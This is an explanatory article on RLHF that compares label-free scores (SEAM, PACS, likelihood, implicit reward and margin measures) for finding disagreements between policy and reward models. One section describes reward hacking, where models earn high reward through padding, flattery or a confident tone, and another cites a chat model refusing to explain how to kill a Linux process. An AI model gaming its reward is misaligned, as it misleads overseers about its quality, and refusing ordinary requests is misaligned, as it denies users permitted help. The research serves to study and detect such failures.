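# Measuring disagreement between policy models and reward models without human labels

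## Policy models, reward models and what their disagreement means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It involves two models. The policy model writes the answers and is the model that RLHF is meant to improve. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which stands in for a person's opinion of that answer. Because human judgment is slow and expensive, developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and then use it to grade the policy model's answers.

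This works only if the reward model can grade the answers that this particular policy model produces. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people pairs of answers from two policy models. The reward model and the people preferred different answers in roughly 35 to 40% of pairs. Measuring that share, the human-measured mismatch, requires human judgments, an expense the reward model was supposed to remove. Several researchers have therefore proposed label-free scores, which are computed from the models' outputs without new human judgments of the answers. Two such scores are SEAM, from *It Takes Two*, and the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS), from *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025). They measure different things, although both papers describe their score as a measure of the discrepancy or conflict between the policy model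 and the reward model.

### The three training stages

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the standard pipeline, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a language model that can already predict text and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. They look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(y\mid x)]$$

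where x is a prompt, y is an answer, D is the dataset, E is the average over it, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes exactly y in response to x. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The policy that comes out of this stage is the base policy, π_base.

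Good answers are costly to write, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reward modelling uses that. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the preferred one, y_w, over the other, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the two rewards into a probability that a person prefers y_w, and training minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$$

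where r(x, y) is the reward, the average runs over the recorded comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a person prefers y_w. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters this loss, so adding five points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a shift for each prompt. So a reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. Any disagreement score has to compare answers to the same prompt, or first put rewards from different prompts on a common scale. Rafailov and colleagues also note that developers often build the reward model from the base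 policy by adding a layer that outputs one number. When they do, the two models may well share blind spots.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x))$$

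Here D is the set of prompts, and the average is over answers that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] over those same answers. It is zero when the policy is identical to the base policy, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the base policy would rarely write. The positive number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

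### Where the penalised objective leads

The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

where Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_base). Substituting the definition of π* turns this into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is at π = π*.

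For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. The odds of A against B after training are the odds before training, multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the base policy writes A ten times as often as B, and the reward model gives B one point more. With β = 0.5 the reward multiplies B's relative odds by about 7.4, and A stays slightly ahead. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and B ends up some 2,200 times as likely as A. If the reward model was wrong about B, a mistake that hardly mattered before training now decides what the policy writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: an error that is rare under the base model may become common under an optimised one. (Real training runs stop well short of the exact optimum, so these figures indicate a direction and not a forecast.)

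The PACS paper by Liu and colleagues gives a simpler optimum, with probability proportional to exp(r), which omits the base policy and β. This solves a different problem, in which the KL penalty is replaced by an entropy bonus that favours spreading probability over many answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the optimum for that objective as proportional to exp(r/β) alone. A policy fully trained on it has log-probabilities that correspond to the rewards. Under the KL-penalised objective, the change in log-probability from base policy to trained policy corresponds to the rewards, but log π_base need not. A gap between the reward and the base policy's log-probability is therefore not a malfunction in itself, but it identifies answers whose ranking reinforcement learning will tend to overturn, which is useful to anyone who doubts the reward.

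### Reward hacking and objective mismatch

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended. Typical examples are padded answers, flattery and a confident tone, when the reward model scores them well but people do not. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward while degrading the true objective. Definitions differ in how much damage they require. Skalse and colleagues, cited in the same survey, require that optimising the proxy make true performance worse. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey, require only that high predicted reward come without similarly high true utility, so a run in which reward rises while quality stays flat would count.

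Good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out reward hacking, because the optimised policy may write answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) classify this problem as objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to carry out a task. The agent is trained to predict accurately, but the designer wants it to succeed at the task, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

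*The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, argues that RLHF suffers from a mismatch between the reward model, the policy and the evaluations of the finished system, which developers optimise separately but assume to be correlated. Reward models typically reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out human preferences, yet developers tend to treat rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. One of the paper's examples of the result is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process". It is a position paper and offers no way to find the prompts where the three parts disagree. SEAM and PACS attempt to find prompts where the reward model and the policy disagree.

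### Three gaps

When people replace the evaluations, preferences can differ between the reward model and people, between the policy and people, and between the policy and the reward model. A real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, shows how these three gaps relate. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The human participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The table keeps that preference fixed and lists each hypothetical combination of reward model and policy preferences.

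| Higher reward | More likely under the policy | Reward model vs people | Policy vs people | Policy vs reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa | closed | closed | closed |
| Zuma | Ramaphosa | open | closed | open |
| Ramaphosa | Zuma | closed | open | open |
| Zuma | Zuma | open | open | closed |

All of these combinations are plausible. A reward model that has learned to give short answers higher scores might favour Zuma, and so might a policy trained mostly on old news.

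With two answers and no ties, either none of the gaps is open or exactly two are. (With three or more answers, all three orderings can differ at once.) So if the policy and reward model disagree about this pair, exactly one of them disagrees with people, but their disagreement does not show which. If they agree, they may both be wrong. Comparing only the two models cannot distinguish the row in which both favour Zuma from the row in which both favour Ramaphosa.

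In the PACS paper, Liu and colleagues accept the risk of trusting agreement between the models because they start from a strong base policy, whose behaviour they consider generally trustworthy. They divide disagreement into two kinds. In "complementary knowledge", one model can correct the other, as when the base policy readily writes advice on grooming trafficking victims and a reward model trained on this category of harm penalises it. In "shared ignorance", neither model has the relevant knowledge. Their example is an answer on how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals, a category missing from both models' training. The base policy gave the answer a low probability, possibly for unrelated reasons, while the reward model gave it a high reward of 3.91. Liu and colleagues concede that the two kinds are hard to tell apart, and recommend sending all high-conflict cases for outside review.

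That seems a sensible use of disagreement. The claim that agreement carries little risk is weaker, because it depends entirely on the base policy being good in the relevant area, and a reward model built from the same base policy is a less independent check.

Treating "people" as a single group is also a simplification. PRISM covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries because preferences vary from person to person. Few would dispute the name of a president, but on questions of tone or politics, whether a gap is open can depend on who is judging.

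### Two quantities under one name

SEAM starts from a reward model's errors. Lu and colleagues define the "seamlessness" of a prompt as a sum over answers that the reward model misjudges, in which each term is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\times\,\epsilon(x,y)$$

that is, the probability that the base policy writes the answer, times the size of the reward model's mistake about it. (Despite the name, this product is larger where the two models fit together worse.) A serious misjudgment of an answer that the policy would never write adds almost nothing, and a moderate one about a common answer adds a good deal.

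PACS takes several answers to one prompt and compares each one's position by reward with its position by the base policy's log-probability. A high score means that the two orderings differ. PACS has no term for error, so the score doesn't show which ordering people would endorse.

The SEAM product and PACS give nearly opposite results on the South African example, where the Ramaphosa answer counts as correct and the Zuma answer as the mistake. If both models rank Zuma higher, the product is large because the reward model is wrong about an answer the policy is likely to write, but PACS is low because the orderings match. If the reward model ranks Ramaphosa higher and the policy ranks Zuma higher, the product is zero because the reward model has made no error, but PACS is high. If the reward model ranks Zuma higher and the policy ranks Ramaphosa higher, PACS is again high, and the product is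 positive but small because the policy seldom writes "Zuma".

That last case shows a weakness in weighting errors by the base policy's probabilities. Reinforcement learning would push this policy towards the Zuma answer and, with a small β, could make it the policy's usual answer. The weights reflect the policy at the start of training, so they can be badly out of date by the end.

SEAM's formula relies on the idea of a "misjudgment", which presupposes a right answer, so SEAM measures the gap between reward model and people, restricted to the answers that matter for a given policy. This doesn't quite match how Lu and colleagues present their work, as a study of the gap between reward model and policy rather than the more familiar gap between reward model and human preferences. PACS compares policy and reward model directly, but it can't show which of them to correct.

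### What "label-free" leaves in

A label-free score needs no new human judgments of the items it scores, but it still depends on older ones, because the reward model is trained on human comparisons and inherits whatever noise and bias they contained. SEAM also needs a reference answer for every prompt, which is an answer already in the dataset that users assume is good. One version of SEAM uses GPT-4 to write worse answers to compare with the reference. PACS needs only the policy's own answers, their rewards and their log-probabilities.

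Researchers also tend to bring human judgment back in when they test a score or act on it, often through a stronger model. Liu and colleagues propose sending high-PACS answers to people, but their experiments used GPT-4o and two larger reward models instead. The larger reward model for the safety task was trained on the full preference dataset, while the reward model under test was trained on only some of its categories. Researchers call a model that stands in for people in this way a gold reward model, or a gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks reward hacking by grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that the gold judge "is not ground truth".

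Some pipelines use no human comparisons, even to train the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model supplies the preferences, and the reward model inherits that model's biases. A label-free score can still measure disagreement between the policy and the reward model, but reducing that disagreement brings the policy closer to the AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

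## Choosing a score for what the policy model prefers

To compare a policy model with a reward model, researchers need a score from the policy for each answer. They have used several versions of the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, the change in that probability over training, and the grade the policy gives the answer when prompted. These scores can rank the same pair of answers differently, so some of the measured disagreement with the reward model can come from the choice of score.

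### Log-probability and length

The most direct candidate is the total log-probability of the answer,

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the t-th token, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and |y| is the number of tokens. This is cheap, because the policy doesn't have to write anything. One pass over an existing answer gives every token's probability at once. It does require access to those probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer in full.

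Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the total, and long answers tend to score lower than short ones whatever they contain. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 4 in 10^20. The policy will almost never write that exact answer twice, even if it often gives the same advice in other words. Total log-probability is therefore the right measure of how often the policy will write a particular string, which is what the probability in SEAM's product represents, but it greatly understates how often the policy will write something with the same meaning.

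The usual remedy is the length-normalised log-likelihood:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The average log-probability per token is an answer's total log-probability divided by its length in tokens, and it takes no extra compute. Dividing by length can change which of two answers scores higher. It removes the automatic penalty on long answers but favours predictable text, since stock phrases, repetition and words copied from the prompt all raise the average.

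### Does a higher likelihood mean a better answer?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether language models' likelihoods rank answers the way people do. Their measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other one. They evaluated more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on most datasets, while random guessing would score 50%.

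The table gives their results for one model, Zephyr 7B, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Dataset | Total log-probability, before → after DPO | Length-normalised, before → after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF test set (crowdworkers compare assistant replies) | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences test set (Reddit votes) | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% |
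| Alpaca Farm (several raters per pair, ties removed) | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise (model-written answers) | 78.9% → 79.6% | 94.3% → 95.1% |

On the Reddit data, total log-probability picks the preferred comment only about one time in four, far below chance. Length is probably the cause, since preferred answers are usually longer, as Chen and colleagues note. Normalising for length recovers much of the loss on the Reddit data, but it only brings accuracy near chance on the first three datasets. The effect of DPO is too small to distinguish from sampling error, which is about ±1.6 points with 1,000 examples.

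The synthetic pairs are an exception, perhaps because their worse answers are plainly worse. Scores on UltraFeedback and StackExchange Preferences aren't directly comparable with the rest, because these datasets can have more than two answers per prompt and a model scores a point only if it ranks them all correctly. With UltraFeedback's four answers, chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%, so the models' scores of 1 to 4% are poor but not as bad as they look.

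An accuracy of 100% isn't the right target either, since people disagree with one another and reward models also fall well short of it. But an accuracy near 50% is a serious problem for a label-free score. Suppose the reward model is right about 70% of pairs, the policy's likelihood is right about 52%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 49% of pairs, and the reward model will be wrong in 32% of those. Its overall error rate is 30%, so flagging disagreements would be little better than flagging pairs at random. If the likelihood were also right 70% of the time, the reward model would be wrong in half of the flagged pairs.

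That calculation gives slight and extreme disagreements the same weight, and it uses accuracy on dataset answers, many of which the policy would never write. A model can write good answers even if its likelihoods do a poor job of ranking answers it didn't write. Chen and colleagues also warn against using ranking accuracy to measure a model's quality. When they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, its ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base policy's) rose together at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

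They are also cautious about the length-normalised score, because nobody has a clear way to sample answers in proportion to it. It measures how predictable the text is, and it is less closely related to the policy's behaviour than the total score is.

### Correcting for how common an answer is

Length is only one reason why a good answer may have a low probability. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a language model will write the first far more often because people do. The problem is worse when a question has several different right answers. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but we wouldn't expect a model to name them equally often.

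Their correction subtracts the answer's general tendency to appear. The derivation imagines an agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, or, when someone requests a wrong answer, one it believes to be right. Let p_V be the probability, by the agent's own beliefs, that answer y is correct. The probability that the agent writes y when asked for a correct answer, p_G, is then p_V times the average chance that it picks y from among the correct answers. The probability that it writes y when asked for an *incorrect* answer, p_G′, is 1 − p_V times the corresponding chance for incorrect answers. Dividing one by the other gives

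$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\times r$$

where r is the chance of picking y when it is incorrect, divided by the chance of picking it when it is correct. If a common phrase is equally common in both roles, r is 1, and the log-odds that the answer is correct equal log p_G − log p_G′. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that they cannot easily check whether r is close to 1 in a real model.

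This gives a score that needs two passes, one with the ordinary prompt and one with a prompt for a wrong answer:

$$s_{\mathrm{Neg}} = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid \text{a request for a wrong answer to } x)$$

A simpler version replaces the second term with the answer's log-probability when there is no prompt at all. This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and answer:

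$$s_{\mathrm{PMI}} = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y)$$

If a model writes "heart attack" twelve times as often as "myocardial infarction" whether or not it is given the question, the two phrases get equal PMI scores. Both corrections should also remove some of the length penalty, since the subtracted term is a sum over the same tokens.

The experiments used three tasks, and no model had yet received any extra training. IFEval has instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. HumanEval has Python exercises, and the third task is to name members of a category. For each score, the table gives the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect answer to the same prompt (random scores would give 50%). It also gives the Pearson correlation between the score and the model's own grades of the answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line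 relationship.

| Score | IFEval | HumanEval | Category members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total log-probability | 57.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.34 | 66.9%, 0.32 |
| PMI | 81.0%, 0.44 | 72.9%, 0.22 | 77.7%, 0.50 |
| Wrong-answer prompt | 64.5%, 0.25 | 71.1%, 0.39 | 81.2%, 0.48 |

The first row is similar to what Chen and colleagues measured, but with newer models (Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma 4 31B for HumanEval) and with correctness in place of human preference. Uncorrected likelihood again performs only moderately. Both corrections separate correct from incorrect answers better than uncorrected likelihood does on every task. Rodriguez and colleagues write that both also improve the correlation on every task, but in their figures PMI lowers it on HumanEval, from 0.34 to 0.22. Neither correction is best on every task, and the IFEval test set has only 20 prompts, so anyone choosing between them should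 try both on their own task. The wrong-answer prompt is riskier because post-training rarely covers requests for wrong answers.

### Asking the policy for a grade

A more direct approach is to put the question and the answer into a new prompt and ask the same model whether the answer is correct. The score is

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid \text{grading prompt})}{\pi(\text{No}\mid \text{grading prompt})}$$

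This takes one pass with a longer prompt. If a provider hides token probabilities, a plain Yes or No answer still gives a coarse score. The score is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and some models tend to answer Yes regardless of the question.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's grades match its own answers. A model that always approves would score perfectly on a naive version of this test. To prevent that, they asked for a deliberately wrong answer about half the time on some tasks, and on others had the model choose between two options in random order. Chance is about 50%. On average, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, 60%. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task where a persona conflicts with an instruction.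 Newer models may well do better.

To close the gap, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model over several rounds on the cases where its answer and grade agreed. Alpaca-30B's consistency rose to about 94%. Its answers also improved and its grades became more accurate, without any labelled data.

That test covers only answers the model produces, and it reduces each judgment to yes or no. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared scores over whole sets of candidate answers, including unlikely ones. In one of their examples, "fruit" is Gemma 2 2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answers No when asked whether olives are fruit. For this model, the Pearson correlation between the log-odds of writing an answer and the log-odds of approving it was 0.76 on naming a word's category and 0.58 on finding synonyms in context. Part of this correlation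 arises because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among correct category answers alone, the correlation was 0.55. On two datasets with only correct answers, it was 0.19 (TriviaQA) and 0.06 (predicting the last word of a passage). The likelihood covers only the answer's first token, so these results don't transfer directly to long answers.

RankAlign is also a training method. It takes two prompt-and-answer pairs and trains the model to give a higher grade to the one with the higher likelihood. Correlations rose by about 0.32 on average, to 0.94 for categories, 0.77 for synonyms, 0.57 for TriviaQA and 0.60 for the last-word task. But performance sometimes fell sharply. On TriviaQA, the share of correct answers that Gemma ranked among its 100 most likely continuations fell from 89% to 45%, and the share it approved fell from 64% to 40%. This is to be expected,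 because training grades to follow likelihoods makes them agree even where the likelihood is wrong.

The 2026 paper instead trains the likelihoods to follow the grades. In *RankAlign*, this direction had worked less well, and on synonyms it lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.47. The newer method applies the frequency correction during training, compares only answers to the same prompt, and adds correctness labels where they are available, so it is not label-free. With it, Rodriguez and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.76 on HumanEval, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, without making the grades less accurate. Without the correction in training, the correlation was 0.60. On IFEval, though, the wrong-answer version made Gemma 2 worse at separating correct from incorrect answers.

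Grades have an advantage over likelihoods for checking a reward model because they are meant to measure the same thing, how good a response is. But a model's grades and likelihoods have low correlations, so the two would often flag different items. A grade may show which errors the policy can detect, but only the likelihood gives an idea of what it will write.

### Implicit reward

The remaining score uses two versions of the policy. Rearranging the closed form for the optimal KL-penalised policy gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_base(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The first term is the implicit reward, and for any policy π trained from π_base it is

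$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Z(x) term cancels between answers to the same prompt, so at the optimum the difference in implicit reward between two answers equals their difference in reward. This is also the basis for recovering a reward function from a trained policy. Computing the implicit reward of an answer takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. Anything that affects both models equally, such as how common a phrase is, cancels out.

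Before training, the policy is identical to the base policy, so the implicit reward of every answer is zero and can't be used to predict conflicts in advance. The implicit reward also measures how training changed the policy, which is easy to confuse with what the policy prefers. Suppose the base policy writes answer A ten times as often as B, and the trained policy only four times as often. The implicit reward is higher for B, even though the trained policy still writes A more often.

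Chen and colleagues found this to be the normal case. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), so it falls as the implicit margin grows, whatever the starting likelihoods. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had changed order. They also proved that if the base policy's log-probability is higher for the worse answer than for the better one by c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69 on every pair. With β = 0.1 and c = 30, a difference that long answers easily reach, it has to drop to 0.05.

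By their formula, perfect training would multiply the base policy's odds by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of people who prefer the better answer. That is about 59,000 if α is 0.75 and β is 0.1. On Alpaca Farm, the median length-normalised accuracy over a range of β values would then be 97 or 98% for three of the four models they examined and 73% for Gemma 7B, but the actual figures were 53 or 54%. So the closed form poorly predicts how a DPO-trained policy will rank answers in practice, and the policy's implicit rewards and likelihoods need separate treatment.

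### Reward margins against policy margins

For a preference pair, the explicit margin is the difference between the rewards that a reward model gives the two answers, and the implicit margin is the difference between their implicit rewards. Comparing the two is already a label-free disagreement score. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from this comparison:

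$$M_+ = [r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)] - [\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)]$$

Here y_w is the answer that the reward model prefers. The ordinary implicit reward is zero before training, so β times the length-normalised log-likelihood replaces it. M_+ is largest when the reward model strongly favours one answer and the policy strongly favours the other.

One of their pairs shows the danger of training on such cases. The reward model gave the wrong answer a lead of 6.2 points, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5, so M_+ came to 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. To avoid selecting such pairs, Huang and colleagues take absolute values:

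$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)|$$

The same pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. M_AP is high when the reward model has a clear preference and the policy has almost none. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest M_AP beat the same models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. The result depends on β, which sets how much the policy's margin counts relative to the reward margin and needs tuning. At very small values only the reward margin affects the ranking of pairs, and at very large values only the policy's margin does.

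M_AP suits their purpose, but it discards the contradictions that someone auditing a reward model wants to find, so M_+ is better for auditing. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck the top 10% of pairs by each score, it agreed with the reward model noticeably less often on the pairs chosen by M_+. Extreme conflicts between reward and likelihood therefore seem to contain more reward-model errors, even if ordinary conflicts are weak evidence of error. However, this check relied on another model, not human raters.

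In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.2 3B model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and computed implicit margins from the resulting change in its log-probabilities. On UltraFeedback, these margins correlated only weakly with those of a strong external reward model, and some pairs had a large positive margin on one measure and a large negative margin on the other. Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model agreed closely, so the 1B model can substitute for the 3B model to save compute, but two models from the same family may share mistakes.

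Their selection method, BeeS, converts each margin m_i to a probability p_i that the dataset's label is right and combines the probabilities:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two sources at 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. The formula assumes that the sources err independently. Deng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule and had GPT-4 judge the results. Neither margin was reliable alone. On Reddit summaries, pairs with large explicit margins gave a win rate of 66%, large implicit margins 31%, random pairs 47% and BeeS 83%. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, large implicit margins did better than large explicit ones, at 92% against 82%, and BeeS reached 90%.

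These recommendations seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues look for small policy margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does too, treating pairs with a small implicit gap as harder and so more useful for training. Deng and colleagues favour large margins, and in their tests pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets. The most likely explanation for their disagreement with Huang and colleagues is that the two groups used the same name for different measures. Huang and colleagues used the length-normalised likelihood of an untrained policy, which indicates what the policy has yet to learn. Deng and colleagues used the implicit reward of a small model already trained on part of the dataset. That model acts as a second reward model, so a large positive margin supports the label.

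### Which score for which purpose

| Purpose | Score | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how often the policy will write a given answer | Total log-probability | One pass | Falls with length and ignores paraphrases |
| Compare the policy's ordering of several answers with the reward model's | Length-normalised log-likelihood | One pass | Favours predictable text; near chance on several human preference sets |
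| Rank correct answers above incorrect ones when wording varies in commonness | PMI or wrong-answer correction | Two passes | The better correction varies by task |
| Get the policy's opinion of whether an answer is correct | Yes/No grade | One pass with a grading prompt | Depends on wording; may not match what the policy writes |
| See what training has encouraged | Implicit reward | One pass through each of two models | Zero before training; measures change, not the final ranking |
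| Choose pairs the policy has yet to learn | M_AP | Reward scores plus one pass per answer | Needs a tuned β; hides direct contradictions |
| Find likely reward-model errors | M_+ | Reward scores plus one pass per answer | Needs a tuned β; the policy may be the one in error |

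## Scoring a prompt with deliberately wrong answers (SEAM)

SEAM uses answers that are known to be bad before anyone judges them. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues collect thirty answers that ought to be worse than the reference answer and check whether the reward model scores any of them above the reference. SEAM is defined to weight each of these mistakes by how likely the policy is to write that answer, but the formula used in the published experiments weights them differently, which changes what we can conclude from the results.

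### From the definition to a sum

Written out in full, the seamlessness of a prompt x is

$$S(x) = \int \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\epsilon(x,y)\,dP_h(y)$$

where P_h is the distribution of answers that the reward model misjudges and ε, as before, is the size of the mistake. Nobody can list all such answers, so SEAM replaces the integral with a sum over a sample of N wrong answers, y_1 to y_N:

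$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_i\mid x)\,\epsilon(x,y_i)$$

The error compares each wrong answer with the reference answer, y_ref:

$$\epsilon(x,y_i) = \max\{\,r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}),\; 0\,\}$$

If the reward model scores the wrong answer below the reference, the error is zero, however narrow the margin. If it scores the wrong answer two points above the reference, the error is 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a prediction that 88% of people would prefer the wrong answer.

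If the sampled answers are all different and all worse than the reference, the sum is a lower bound on the average amount by which the policy's bad answers outscore the reference. The bound is very loose, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely and thirty of them cover almost none of what the policy might write. The samples are useful only as examples of the kinds of mistake the policy might make. Lu and colleagues replace the probability with the length-normalised log-likelihood to keep short answers from dominating the sum.

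### Where the wrong answers come from

SEAM has three versions, which differ only in how they obtain the wrong answers. All three use questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

The Contrast version uses reference answers from other questions. To find them, it searches more than a million StackExchange question-answer pairs for the 30 questions closest to the original, using SimCSE, a model that gives similar sentences similar vectors. Their cosine similarity to the original must be between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The lower limit keeps the answers on topic, and the upper limit is meant to exclude questions so similar that their answers would also be correct.

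Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* to test reward models. One of their examples pairs a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) with the same question about additive models (red, green and blue). A sound reward model should give each answer a higher reward under its own question than under the other. They built such pairs from four datasets, covering StackExchange answers, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing, and tested reward models based on LLaMA 7B. The table shows how often each reward model, and a majority of three people, made the right choice. Random guessing would score 50%.

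| Judge | Ordinary preference pairs | Own answer vs similar question's answer | Own question vs similar question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward model | 75.6% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward model also trained on contrast examples | 76.6% | 64.2% | 62.9% |
| People | not measured | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The standard reward model is reasonably accurate on ordinary pairs but does little better than chance on the contrast pairs. Training on contrast examples improves accuracy on the contrast pairs but hardly changes it on ordinary pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss most of the difference between the two reward models.

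Shen and colleagues trained one StackExchange policy with each reward model and had people rate the policies' answers to 500 questions. Usefulness rose from 50.9% with the standard reward model to 57.8% with the other, a statistically significant gain. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that borrowed answers expose a weakness in the reward model that affects training.

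It also raises a problem for SEAM, because on StackExchange alone the standard reward model chose the right answer 50.1% of the time. If the reward models in the SEAM experiments were no better, about fifteen of the thirty borrowed answers would score higher than the reference on a typical prompt. The errors would then mostly reflect how appealing the borrowed answers are in general compared with the reference, and would depend little on the question. Lu and colleagues used newer Llama 2 models, which may do better.

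In the GPT version, GPT-4 writes the wrong answers. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and a request for 30 different answers of lower quality. Each should contain factual errors, a misunderstanding of the question, irrelevant information or bad grammar, and the mistakes should vary. The answers are fluent and on topic, so they are probably closer to a language model's real mistakes than an answer to a different question would be. But the list of faults limits what the test can find, since it leaves out flattery and unearned confidence, for example.

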